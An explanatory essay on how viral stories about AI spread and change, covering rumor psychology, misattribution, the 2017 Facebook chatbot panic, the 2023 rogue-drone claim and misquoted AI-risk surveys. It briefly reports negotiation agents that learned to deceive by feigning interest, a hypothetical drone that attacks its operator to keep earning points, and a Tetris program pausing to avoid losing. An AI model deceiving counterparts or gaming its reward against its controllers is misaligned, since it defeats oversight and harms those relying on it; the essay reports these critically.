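# How viral stories about AI spread and shape public and policy beliefs

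## What is a viral narrative about AI?

A viral narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is a story about the technology that very many people share within a short time. In March 2026, social media users shared the story of Paul Conyngham, a Sydney technology entrepreneur who used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to help make a cancer vaccine for a dying dog called Rosie. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, resigned with a warning on the social network X that AI could end humanity. His post had over 115 million views about a day later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, took the opposite view the same year in a post titled "Turns out Generative AI was a scam". Others had already reached that conclusion from a figure credited to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that 95% of companies'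 generative-AI pilots brought no measurable return.

Such stories are as old as the field. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and colleagues introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research funding proposal, and by 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was complaining of daily reports that computers would soon take people's jobs. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) tells this history. It belongs to a line of work on "imaginaries", the shared pictures of the future that people attach to a technology and that affect how they design, use and regulate it. Other researchers have measured news coverage. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a study of 30 years of *New York Times* articles that found growing worry about losing control of AI alongside hope for its use in healthcare. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that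 statements by leaders and experts took up more of the coverage after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

### Narrative, rumor, viral, misattribution

A narrative is a story that links events, causes and actors and implies what should be done. A number such as the 95% figure becomes a narrative only when someone adds a cause (the technology does not work) and a lesson (stop paying for it). In Rosie's story, the events are a cancer that chemotherapy and surgery failed to stop, injections in December 2025 and February 2026, and tumors that shrank. The cause is AI, and the leading actors are a determined owner and a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew the lesson on X: "This should be a company."

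The same events can be told as a different story. Therapeutic Innovation Australia, which supports the laboratory where scientists made the vaccine, gives the main role to Australia's shared sequencing and RNA facilities in *The story behind the headlines* (2026). The lesson of its version is that researchers need access to such facilities.

A rumor is smaller than a narrative. It is an unverified claim that people pass on while they try to make sense of an uncertain situation. "The vaccine shrank the tumors" was a rumor in mid-March, since nobody had tested it and many people wanted to know how AI would affect medicine. Rumors can turn out to be true. "Viral" means widely shared in a short time, and there is no agreed number of views at which a story becomes viral.

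Misattribution means crediting a claim to the wrong source, or to a source that said something weaker or different. Conyngham told *The Australian*, "I'm under no illusion that this is a cure", and *Fortune* repeated the remark in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke ...* (Ma, 2026). Citing Conyngham for the claim that ChatGPT cured a dog's cancer is therefore misattribution, even if the link leads to a real interview.

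### Spread, accuracy, belief and action

People often confuse four things about a viral story: how far it spreads, whether it is accurate, whether people come to believe it, and whether anyone acts on it. Each requires a different kind of evidence.

Spread is the easiest feature of a viral narrative to count, but the counts are easy to overinterpret. Altman's post about Rosie had 1.3 million views, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer ...* (2026), and the heads of other AI projects shared the story too. But a view only means that a post appeared on a screen, not that anyone read it. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay of about 5,000 words that compared the state of AI with February 2020, the last weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic upended daily life. In *Something big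 is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer expected most people to be "blindsided". The technology writer Om Malik, in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), put the essay's views at over 75 million and guaranteed that very few people had read the whole thing. His only evidence was that he had tried and failed to finish it a dozen times. The view count is consistent with his claim, though, and it also includes people who shared the essay to mock it.

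A story usually contains several claims, and some may be accurate while others are not. Rosie's contains at least three. The first, that the tumors shrank, has reasonable support. Conyngham estimated the reduction at about 75%, and the university scientists who worked on the case also reported a large one, though one tumor did not respond. The second, that the vaccine shrank them, has much weaker support. Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist who co-founded a biotech startup, pointed out that Rosie was also getting a PD-1 inhibitor, an established immunotherapy drug that exposes cancer cells to the immune system. Peltan thought the drug was the likelier explanation, though Conyngham wrote in August that immunotherapy had failed. The oncologist Justin Stebbing, quoted in PYMNTS's *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026), was not sure how much of the improvement came from the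 vaccine. Tumors of Rosie's type behave unpredictably even without treatment, and one dog with no comparison group cannot show what caused the improvement.

The third claim is that AI made the difference. Peltan said the whole project was possible without ChatGPT. Conyngham replied that a chatbot had also suggested the PD-1 drug. If so, AI may have helped Rosie in a way the headlines left out. Accounts also differ on who designed the vaccine. Ma reported that Pall Thordarson, who directs the RNA Institute at the University of New South Wales, developed it from Conyngham's data. Conyngham credited the final design to Grok, a chatbot from one of OpenAI's competitors.

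There is almost no evidence of how the story of Rosie the dog affected people's beliefs. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about what they concluded from it, and the enthusiastic posts came mostly from people who already expected great things of AI. To learn whether a story changes minds, researchers have to ask people what they believe, and preferably compare those who saw it with similar people who did not.

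Action is easy to see in this case. By August 2026 Conyngham had founded a company, Gamgee, to make such vaccines for other dogs. Gamgee (2026) announced $4 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund, along with clinical studies in Australia, and disclosed in the same release that Rosie's cancer had come back after a later surgery. The funding is only weak evidence that the investors believed the story. A venture investor can back a long shot without thinking it likely to work, and a careful person would want to pay for a trial if the first result proved little. It is also unclear how much the March publicity contributed to the funding. A story can also lead to action without many believers. In early 2026 one person attacked Altman's home and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, which Morris (2026), in *VET*, gives as an extreme case of what stories of AI catastrophe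 might inspire.

### The VET framework

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published VET in June 2026 as a way to sort what people write and say about AI, mainly in the United States. The letters stand for its three dimensions.

Valence runs from very negative to very positive and covers the expected effects of AI, attitudes to related issues such as privacy or wealth inequality, and any good or bad motives that a writer attributes to the AI itself. Effectiveness runs from weak to powerful and covers how often and how badly AI systems err and how consistently they perform. Morris recommends judging it against a realistic baseline, often a typical or expert human doing the same task. A diagnostic program that makes mistakes may still make fewer than doctors do. Trajectory runs from slow to fast and combines the speeds of technical progress, adoption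 by people and organizations, and impact on society. These speeds can differ, as when AI finds promising drug candidates quickly but patient trials and regulatory approval take as long as ever.

Morris thinks four combinations account for most of the American discussion. The fourth, Normalcy, is the position of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to spread and raise productivity.

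| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Rosie's vaccine |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Coxon's resignation post |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Marcus's "scam" post |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | "AI as Normal Technology" |

The three opening examples fit these categories fairly well. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, called Rosie's treatment "a glimpse of the future, with AI accelerating personalized medicine", a phrase that covers all three dimensions. Marcus fits Denial, though for a narrower reason than some others in that group. He thinks the present technical approach, feeding ever more data and computing power to one type of neural network, will never succeed, and he recommends systems that encode knowledge and logic explicitly. The linguist Emily Bender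 and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con*, reject the idea that any computer system could have the richness of human intellect. A strong new model would be evidence against Marcus's position but would hardly weaken theirs.

None of the three examples is a Normalcy story. Morris suggests this is because news outlets and social media tend to amplify extreme and negative material, and "this will take decades and probably be fine" is not extreme or negative.

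### Where the scheme strains

The categories are hard to apply to people who fit two of them. Morris puts Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under Hype for their essays about coming abundance. He also puts them under Doom because both signed the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Morris notes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that experts thought extinction might be near.

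Companies do the same with products. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in 2026 because it could find large numbers of critical security flaws in software. That announcement is both a warning and a strong advertisement for the model's abilities. VET allows only one valence, which forces an artificial choice between positive and negative, because the company claims the model is valuable in the right hands and dangerous in the wrong ones. Hype and Doom agree on effectiveness and trajectory and differ only on valence, so one speaker can move between them without changing any belief about what the technology can do. Morris suggests that frightening stories may lead people to trust AI too much because they portray it as so capable.

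Shumer's essay is even harder to classify. Shumer, an AI executive, warns the public of strong, fast upheaval, but he neither promises abundance nor predicts extinction.

Advocates of Denial can consistently call AI useless and fear that its rapid adoption will do harm. A hospital or a police force can quickly buy a bad system, which then does damage because it is bad. Morris observes that Denial's advocates often make both arguments, and considers the two to be in conflict. The arguments appear to conflict because VET combines technical progress and adoption into one trajectory, but a Denial writer can rate progress as slow and adoption as fast. "Denial" here means any story that AI does not work, has stalled or is mostly a bubble, whatever its author feels about AI. It therefore includes stories by people who regard AI companies as a financial bubble but have nothing against the technology.

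The last problem is that the categories imply a judgment. Morris argues that each of the four exaggerates something, citing evidence such as AI's recent results in mathematics and software security against Normalcy's slow trajectory. A reader who adopts the labels without that evidence may assume that classifying a story is enough to show what is wrong with it.

### Why "viral" and "hype" do not refute a story

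A story is viral when many people pass it on quickly. Both accurate and invented stories can reach 50 million people in a weekend.

"Hype" is more ambiguous because it has two senses. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Calling a story hype in this sense means claiming that it is false or inflated, which requires evidence. In the descriptive sense that VET needs, a hype narrative presents AI as highly capable and its effects as good, and it may be correct. For example, the prediction a few years ago that AI would soon solve long-open problems in mathematics was a hype narrative, and AI has since solved such problems.

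A motive for telling a story does not show whether the story is true. Peltan described the Rosie affair as "a story in search of venture money", and the venture money came five months later. That is a fair reason to look harder at the story. But the strong part of Peltan's case is the PD-1 drug, and that point would be just as strong if Conyngham had never thought of starting a company.

Virality may still be weak evidence about a story's accuracy. If platforms favor extreme and surprising stories, the ones that reach most people are a skewed sample, and some extra initial doubt about them is reasonable. How much is a factual question. The same selection would apply to rebuttals, which also spread more widely with the word "scam" in the title.

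Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier took a more useful approach to Shumer's essay. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing ...* (2026), they granted that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but criticized the essay's tone and its other conclusions, which they called irresponsible.

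## Why do people pass on claims they have not checked?

Om Malik guessed that few of the people who passed on Shumer's essay had read all of it. Nobody seems to have tested that guess, but since the Second World War, when governments feared that rumors would damage morale, researchers have asked why people repeat claims they have not checked.

### Importance times ambiguity

Harvard psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman gave the best-known answer in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) with the formula R ~ i × a, where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Ambiguity can come from a lack of news. According to *World War II rumor clinics helped America battle wild gossip*, Allport and Postman thought it could also come from distrust of the news or unwillingness to accept the facts.

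Allport and Postman's formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, so a rumor needs both. In their example, most Americans know nothing about the price of camels in Afghanistan, but they do not spread rumors about it because they do not care. Rumors also do not spread about something everyone cares about but already knows, such as the date of an election. An authority that can bring ambiguity close to zero can therefore stop the rumors however much people care. If the two factors were added instead, an important subject would keep producing rumors after clear facts had come out. Each factor also amplifies the other, so the same gap in the news should produce more talk about human extinction than about a software update.

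The formula has a weaker basis than its fame suggests. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work instead of deriving it from data on rumors. In the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani observed that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship, which would be hard to do without units for importance or ambiguity. The looser claim that importance matters has better support. Shibutani cites a 1948 study by Leon Festinger and colleagues of a rumor that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school in a housing project was a communist. Among residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard the rumor, compared with 28% of other residents, though this may also be because parents of small children talked to each other more.

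### The razor in the subway

Allport and Postman also studied what happens to a report as it passes from person to person. Someone who could see a projected picture described it, in about twenty details, to a volunteer who could not. That volunteer repeated the description to another, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings.

Allport and Postman used three terms for how a report changes as people retell it. Leveling is the loss of detail, which makes a report shorter and easier to tell. Sharpening is the selection of a few details, which then dominate the account. Assimilation is the drift of a report toward what the tellers already expect or care about. Their most famous example used a picture of a subway car in which a white man holding a razor argues with a Black man. In more than half of the chains of retelling, someone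 said the Black man was holding the razor.

Later writers on eyewitness testimony cited Allport and Postman's study as proof that racial stereotypes make witnesses misperceive or misremember what they saw. But the person who first described the picture was looking at it at the time, and the volunteers who passed the description along never saw it. Treadway and McCloskey documented these distortions in *Cite unseen* (1987). In *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), they concluded that the eyewitness claim rested on inaccurate accounts of the study.

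Some of this simplification survives in teaching material. Macmillan's textbook caption *Spreading Rumors* correctly describes a chain of retellings but says that eventually the man with the razor "was remembered as Black, not White", omitting that this did not happen in every chain. The psychologists who misreported the study had far more time to check it than a newspaper editor would, and they could have found the original in a library.

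### Rumor as a group working something out

Shibutani argued that people who lack reliable news pool what they know and build the most plausible account they can. He disagreed with the chain experiments' treatment of rumor as a defective copy of a good report. Those experiments leave out most of what makes this pooling possible, since the volunteers have no stake in the subject and cannot check anything.

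Field studies give him some support. Theodore Caplow found that many rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific became more accurate as they spread, because the men tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped listening to comrades who had proved unreliable. At a girls' school, Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick had the principal remove four students from class and planted a rumor that missing examinations were the reason. They found no distortion as the rumor spread.

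Pooling knowledge can also lead people to false beliefs. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance, and when it came they interpreted it through stories of French irregular fighters in the war of 1870. Soon they were telling each other that priests were inciting civilians to murder. Shibutani concluded that the outcome depends on how excited people are. When mildly excited, they judge reports critically and the ones that survive are fairly accurate, but when intensely excited, they accept whatever fits the mood. When bored, they pass on stories they do not believe, for entertainment.

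Later psychologists tried to measure the factors Allport and Postman had only named. In a 1991 review, Ralph Rosnow concluded that rumors spread under a combination of personal anxiety, general uncertainty, credulity and involvement in the outcome. Anxiety adds to Allport and Postman's account, since a question can stay open for years without upsetting anyone. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, likewise trace rumors to danger and threat as well as ambiguity, and add that the claims are useful to the people who circulate them. They also followed a company's employees through a period of layoffs. Those who trusted management passed on rumors mainly when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it did so more or less regardless. Official denials therefore work worst on the people who most need convincing. These studies are mostly surveys, though,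 and repeatedly hearing rumors may itself make people anxious and distrustful.

### Inattention, or motive?

Unlike someone repeating a rumor in a trench, someone sharing a link can usually check the claim, often in under a minute. Gordon Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* that people mostly don't check because they are not thinking about accuracy when they share.

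Researchers showed Americans real headlines, some true and some false. They asked one group whether each headline was accurate and another whether they would consider sharing it. About 16% of Republicans in the first group thought a headline about 500 migrants arrested with suicide vests was accurate, but 51% of those in the second would have considered sharing it. Most participants nevertheless said it was important to share only accurate news. In another experiment, the researchers estimated that inattention accounted for about half of the sharing of false headlines, mistaken belief that the headlines were true for a third, and deliberate sharing of known falsehoods for about a sixth. They also messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links from the right-wing sites Breitbart and Infowars, and asked each to rate the accuracy of one nonpolitical headline. Over the following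 day, those users linked to somewhat more reliable news sources.

Other researchers think motive matters more. Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) matched survey answers from over 2,300 American Twitter users to what those users had posted. The people who hated their political opponents were the most likely to share false political news, and they chose stories that made those opponents look bad. On this account, people share stories to help their side, and reminders about accuracy will do little to stop those who want to hurt their opponents.

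These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably differs between topics. Party hatred cannot explain much about a story like Rosie's. A third explanation, that people share claims that would be interesting if true, fits stories about AI better. Sacha Altay and colleagues (2022) asked people how accurate news items were and how interesting they would be if true. Both ratings predicted willingness to share. Participants rated the false items as less accurate than the true ones, but more interesting if true. A person who thinks a story has a one-in-five chance of being true can reasonably pass it on if it would matter enormously, particularly as a question. According to *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society*, people often pass on rumors as questions. These then tend to turn into statements. However, all three research teams studied general or political news, and their findings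 may not carry over to AI.

### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 Facebook researchers published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper on teaching chatbots to bargain. Two programs had to divide some books, hats and balls, and neither knew how much the other valued each item. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then let one copy improve by practicing against another, with a reward for good deals. They kept the second copy fixed because "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". That summer's panic about the chatbots grew from this remark.

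Facebook itself added the first new detail. Its June 14 announcement, *Deal or no deal?*, repeated the remark and continued "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". The outlets that picked this up made the claim stronger and left out the negotiating. The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) appeared on June 19, although its text qualified the claim with "well, kinda" and called the language mostly gibberish. The coverage was still not alarmist the next day, when *The Atlantic* reported that the researchers "had to tweak their model", as quoted by Poetry Foundation (2017).

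On July 14 Mark Wilson of the design site Co.Design added a transcript in which a bot called Alice kept repeating "to me". He also made the tweak sound more final, writing "Then they stopped it," as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. But he did report the true reason for it. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told him that the team wanted bots that could talk to people.

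Over the next two weeks Elon Musk told American governors that AI was an existential risk, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The chatbot story returned at the end of July with a different reason in place of Lewis's. Tech Times reported on July 30 that Facebook had shut the chatbots down "because things got out of hand", and FactorDaily repeated the line to Indian readers. A Digital Journal version, summarized in EEJournal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language*, attributed the shutdown to concerns about losing control of AI. Other headlines described engineers panicking, and one asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein.

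Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own ...*, traced part of how the story spread. Most Indian outlets took it from a news agency, which cited Tech Times, which linked to the website Inquisitr, which had lifted the transcript from Co.Design. The agency also wrongly placed the incident days after the Musk and Zuckerberg quarrel, which made it look like a response to the argument. The Hindu ran the agency's item in one of its sections on August 1, although editors of its main section had looked for the primary source, found only a report of a report, and rejected the item.

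The corrections came quickly. On July 31 Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's co-authors, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post and said that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program That ...* (McKay, 2017) appeared in Gizmodo the same day. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The Independent later added a note to *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking to each ...* (2017) explaining that Facebook had abandoned the experiment because the programs were not doing the required work, not out of fear, but the headline still describes the robots as shut down.

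The claim that Facebook shut the bots down had some basis. Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted from English, and Wilson thought Facebook had probably shut the program down briefly to reprogram it. But the late July versions got the motive wrong. McKay's rebuttal also contained an error, repeating Co.Design's description of the software as a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them.

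The retellings also left out a finding that was stranger and more worrying than the gibberish. Lewis and colleagues reported that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. An agent would feign interest in an item it did not value, then give it up as if making a concession.

### The drone that killed its operator, 2023

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, when the drone's operator told it to hold fire, it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to send it orders. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) published Hamilton's words under the subheading "AI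 – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

News outlets began reporting the story widely on Thursday, June 1. The British broadcaster Channel 4 collected the Vice and Fox News headlines in a fact-check, and The Irish Times published *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) on Friday.

| Version | Wording | What changed |
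|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, in May | "We were training it in simulation" | Added: an imagined case becomes a real test |
| Vice, June 1 | "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test" | Added: "goes rogue". Dropped: the points that gave the drone a reason |
| Fox News | "then takes out control tower" | Sharpened: a communication tower becomes a control tower |
| The Irish Times, June 2 | "reportedly kills operator in test" | Dropped: "simulated", and the quotation marks around "kills" |

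The last version could easily lead a reader who saw only the headline to think that someone had died. The article made clear that no real person was harmed and included the Air Force's denial.

On June 2 the Society added an update to its report, in which Hamilton said that he "misspoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that such an outcome was plausible. UAS Vision's *USAF Official 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test* (2023) reprints the update. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Channel 4 pointed out that outsiders cannot inspect every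 military simulation, but that the only source for this one had withdrawn the claim. The evidence that the simulation never happened is therefore about as strong as it could be.

This story would not have been easy to check, unlike the one about the chatbots. Anyone who opened the Society's page on June 1 would have found a senior officer, in a position to know, quoted as having trained the system. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, posted the passage that day and later added a correction. Posting it does not seem careless. The warning sign was the Air Force's denial, which several outlets printed from the start.

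Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the story had done its damage despite the retraction. "Some people just don't trust the United States military in AI," he said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled ...* (2023). He said that after the retraction, these people told themselves it could have happened. That matches what DiFonzo and Bordia found about distrust. It may also involve the continued influence effect, in which a corrected claim still affects people's reasoning.

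The rumored event did not happen, but people who believed it could have had a point about how software fails. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, who was skeptical of the story from the start, told DefenseScoop that learning systems often exploit their instructions in surprising ways. He gave the example of a Tetris program that paused the game before the last brick fell so that it would never lose. He doubted, however, that such a system would turn on its controller out of any higher understanding.

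### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

Rumor theory fits both stories well, but the fit is less impressive than it sounds. AI mattered to many people in July 2017 and June 2023, and outsiders could not see what was happening in Facebook's laboratory or the Air Force's simulators. Anxiety was also high. Navy Times connected the drone story with a warning from technology executives, published days earlier, that AI could wipe out humanity. Scharre thought that a year earlier the drone story might have interested only a few niche communities.

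But these judgments were all made after the story had gone viral, when it is easy to find importance and ambiguity in it. A harder test is to explain why a similar story did not spread. In March 2017 *Wired* reported that a researcher at OpenAI was building virtual worlds in which bots created their own language. The subject was as important and obscure as Facebook's, yet the report set off no comparable panic, and neither did Facebook's own claim in its first month. Perhaps the transcript made the difference, or Musk, or the word "shut". Any of these can be counted as extra importance or ambiguity, so an editor could not have used the formula in June to decide which story to worry about. To predict spread, researchers would have to measure anxiety, uncertainty and trust before a story appears, then check whether the measurements identify the stories that spread. They would also have to account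 for people copying one another, which models of information cascades describe and Allport and Postman's formula leaves out.

The theory is better at predicting the direction of change. Someone who knew about the chain experiments and how many people had seen *The Terminator* could have guessed in June 2017 that a story about bots with a private language would drift toward rebellion. The mechanism must be different, though. Allport and Postman's volunteers lost details because they could not remember them, while journalists could read the original text online and chose what to leave out. In the drone story, Hamilton made the decisive error before anyone retold it, and most outlets copied it accurately.

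The reasons people repeat a warning do not help to decide whether it is correct. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes warnings of extinction from AI to memories of nuclear fear, lost faith in democratic institutions and competition for attention. He may be right about why people repeat them, but he declares the warnings false before he explains their spread, and anxious people would pass on a sound warning just as readily.

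## How do claims about AI lose or change their source?

Colonel Hamilton said the US Air Force had run a simulation that someone outside the military had only imagined. He may have chosen his words badly. But people often remember a claim and forget its source, and a claim can also change in writing without anyone forgetting anything.

### Forgetting where a claim came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that a memory does not include a record of its origin. People infer the origin when they need it, from how vivid the memory is, what other details come with it and whether it fits what they already know, and they can get it wrong. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of telling someone a joke you first heard from them.

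In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson tested whether people confuse what they have seen with what they have read. They showed people a picture, then had them read a description that mentioned some objects the picture did not contain. One group answered yes or no to whether each object on a list had been in the picture, and often said yes to objects they had only read about. Another group had to choose whether they had seen the object, read about it, both or neither, and the mistake nearly disappeared. Many people still knew the source, but they used that knowledge only when the question required it. Someone who repeats a statistic about AI at dinner is in the same position as the yes-or-no group, because the conversation doesn't require them to recall where they got it.

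Even when people notice that a claim comes from a source they distrust, that distrust can have less effect on their opinion over time. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read identical articles credited to different sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, students were much more likely to have moved toward an article's position if they trusted its source. Four weeks later the gap had closed, partly because students who distrusted the source had moved toward the article's position. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect.

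Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found it under fairly narrow conditions. Both the message and the reason to doubt it had to make a strong impression at the start. The effect was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the reason to doubt it came afterward.

Corrections of viral stories nearly always come after the story, and this order makes the sleeper effect more likely. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the idea to warning labels on false news. A reader who has seen a "disputed" label may later get the same article from a friend without the label and believe it again. Similarly, readers who discounted Shumer's essay in February because he runs an AI company might by summer remember the essay's warning but forget about the company, though nobody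 seems to have checked.

### Repetition

Repetition also makes a claim seem truer, whoever makes it. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In the usual design, volunteers read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. After a correction for small studies with null results that probably went unpublished, repeated statements scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones. This is a small effect, roughly enough to lift an average statement above 64% of the others.

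Relevant knowledge and rewards for accuracy do little to stop repetition from making a statement seem truer. The effect is weaker when people judge a statement's truth on first reading it. Repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements or headlines phrased as questions, so repeating "Is AI a scam?" may increase belief less than repeating "AI is a scam".

People may rate a repeated statement as truer because they forget they read it a few minutes earlier in the same experiment and credit its familiarity to a better source. If so, the effect should grow as memory of the source fades. *The Trajectory of Truth* tested this by having people rate repeated statements immediately and then a day, a week and a month later. The effect appeared every time but shrank with delay, which favors the rival explanation that a repeated statement is easier to process and people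 mistake that ease for truth.

### Citation chains

Scientists write down their sources, so they should be less likely to forget them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscles. Greenberg mapped every English-language paper on the question in the PubMed database. He found 242 papers and 675 citations, with 220,553 citation paths supporting the belief. A citation path is a chain in which each paper cites the next.

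Citation paths multiply quickly without any new evidence. Suppose one laboratory does an experiment and ten reviews follow, each citing the experiment and all the earlier reviews. The first review adds one path back to the experiment, the second adds two, the third four and the tenth 512, for a total of 1,023.

Greenberg found that authors tended not to cite papers that weakened the belief. Papers with no data on the question made the belief seem much better supported, and some authors cited a hypothesis as fact. Others have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. These studies cited one another heavily but only twice cited an article that questioned the operation.

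Debunking does not always help. According to *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, some fundamentally flawed claims have survived for decades in academic papers, including the story that a "Patient Zero" started the American AIDS epidemic. The misreported version of Allport and Postman's subway experiment spread in much the same way.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 the website of Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, claimed that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, citing a recent survey, wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% or more. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes both claims and objects that only 162 people had answered the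 question.

Those people took part in a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Harris's wording comes from a question about the chance that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the 162 gave 10% or more. Harris left out disempowerment and described the 162 as "AI researchers".

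Tegmark's version does not mention control and better fits a different question, about the long-run effect of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, while 25% gave it no chance. This question had 559 answers, so the complaint about 162 people may not apply to Tegmark's version.

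The critic also misread the survey's design by dividing 162 by 4,271 and reporting a response rate of 4%. The survey team randomly assigned people to different questions to keep the survey short, as the survey's lead, Katja Grace, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The 162 were a small random subset of the respondents, and a share of 50% among them has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

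A larger survey followed a year later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues, 15% of those contacted. The results for both years were:

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
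| Same | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that inability to control AI causes it | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Same | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Same | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The 51% came from the question about control, so the figure of "half" held up in a sample four times as large, but only for that question.

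This question drew the highest answers, which is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference was either noise or a known bias, in which people judge a specific scenario more likely than a general one because it resembles what they expect. Noise is a less convincing explanation now that the gap has appeared twice.

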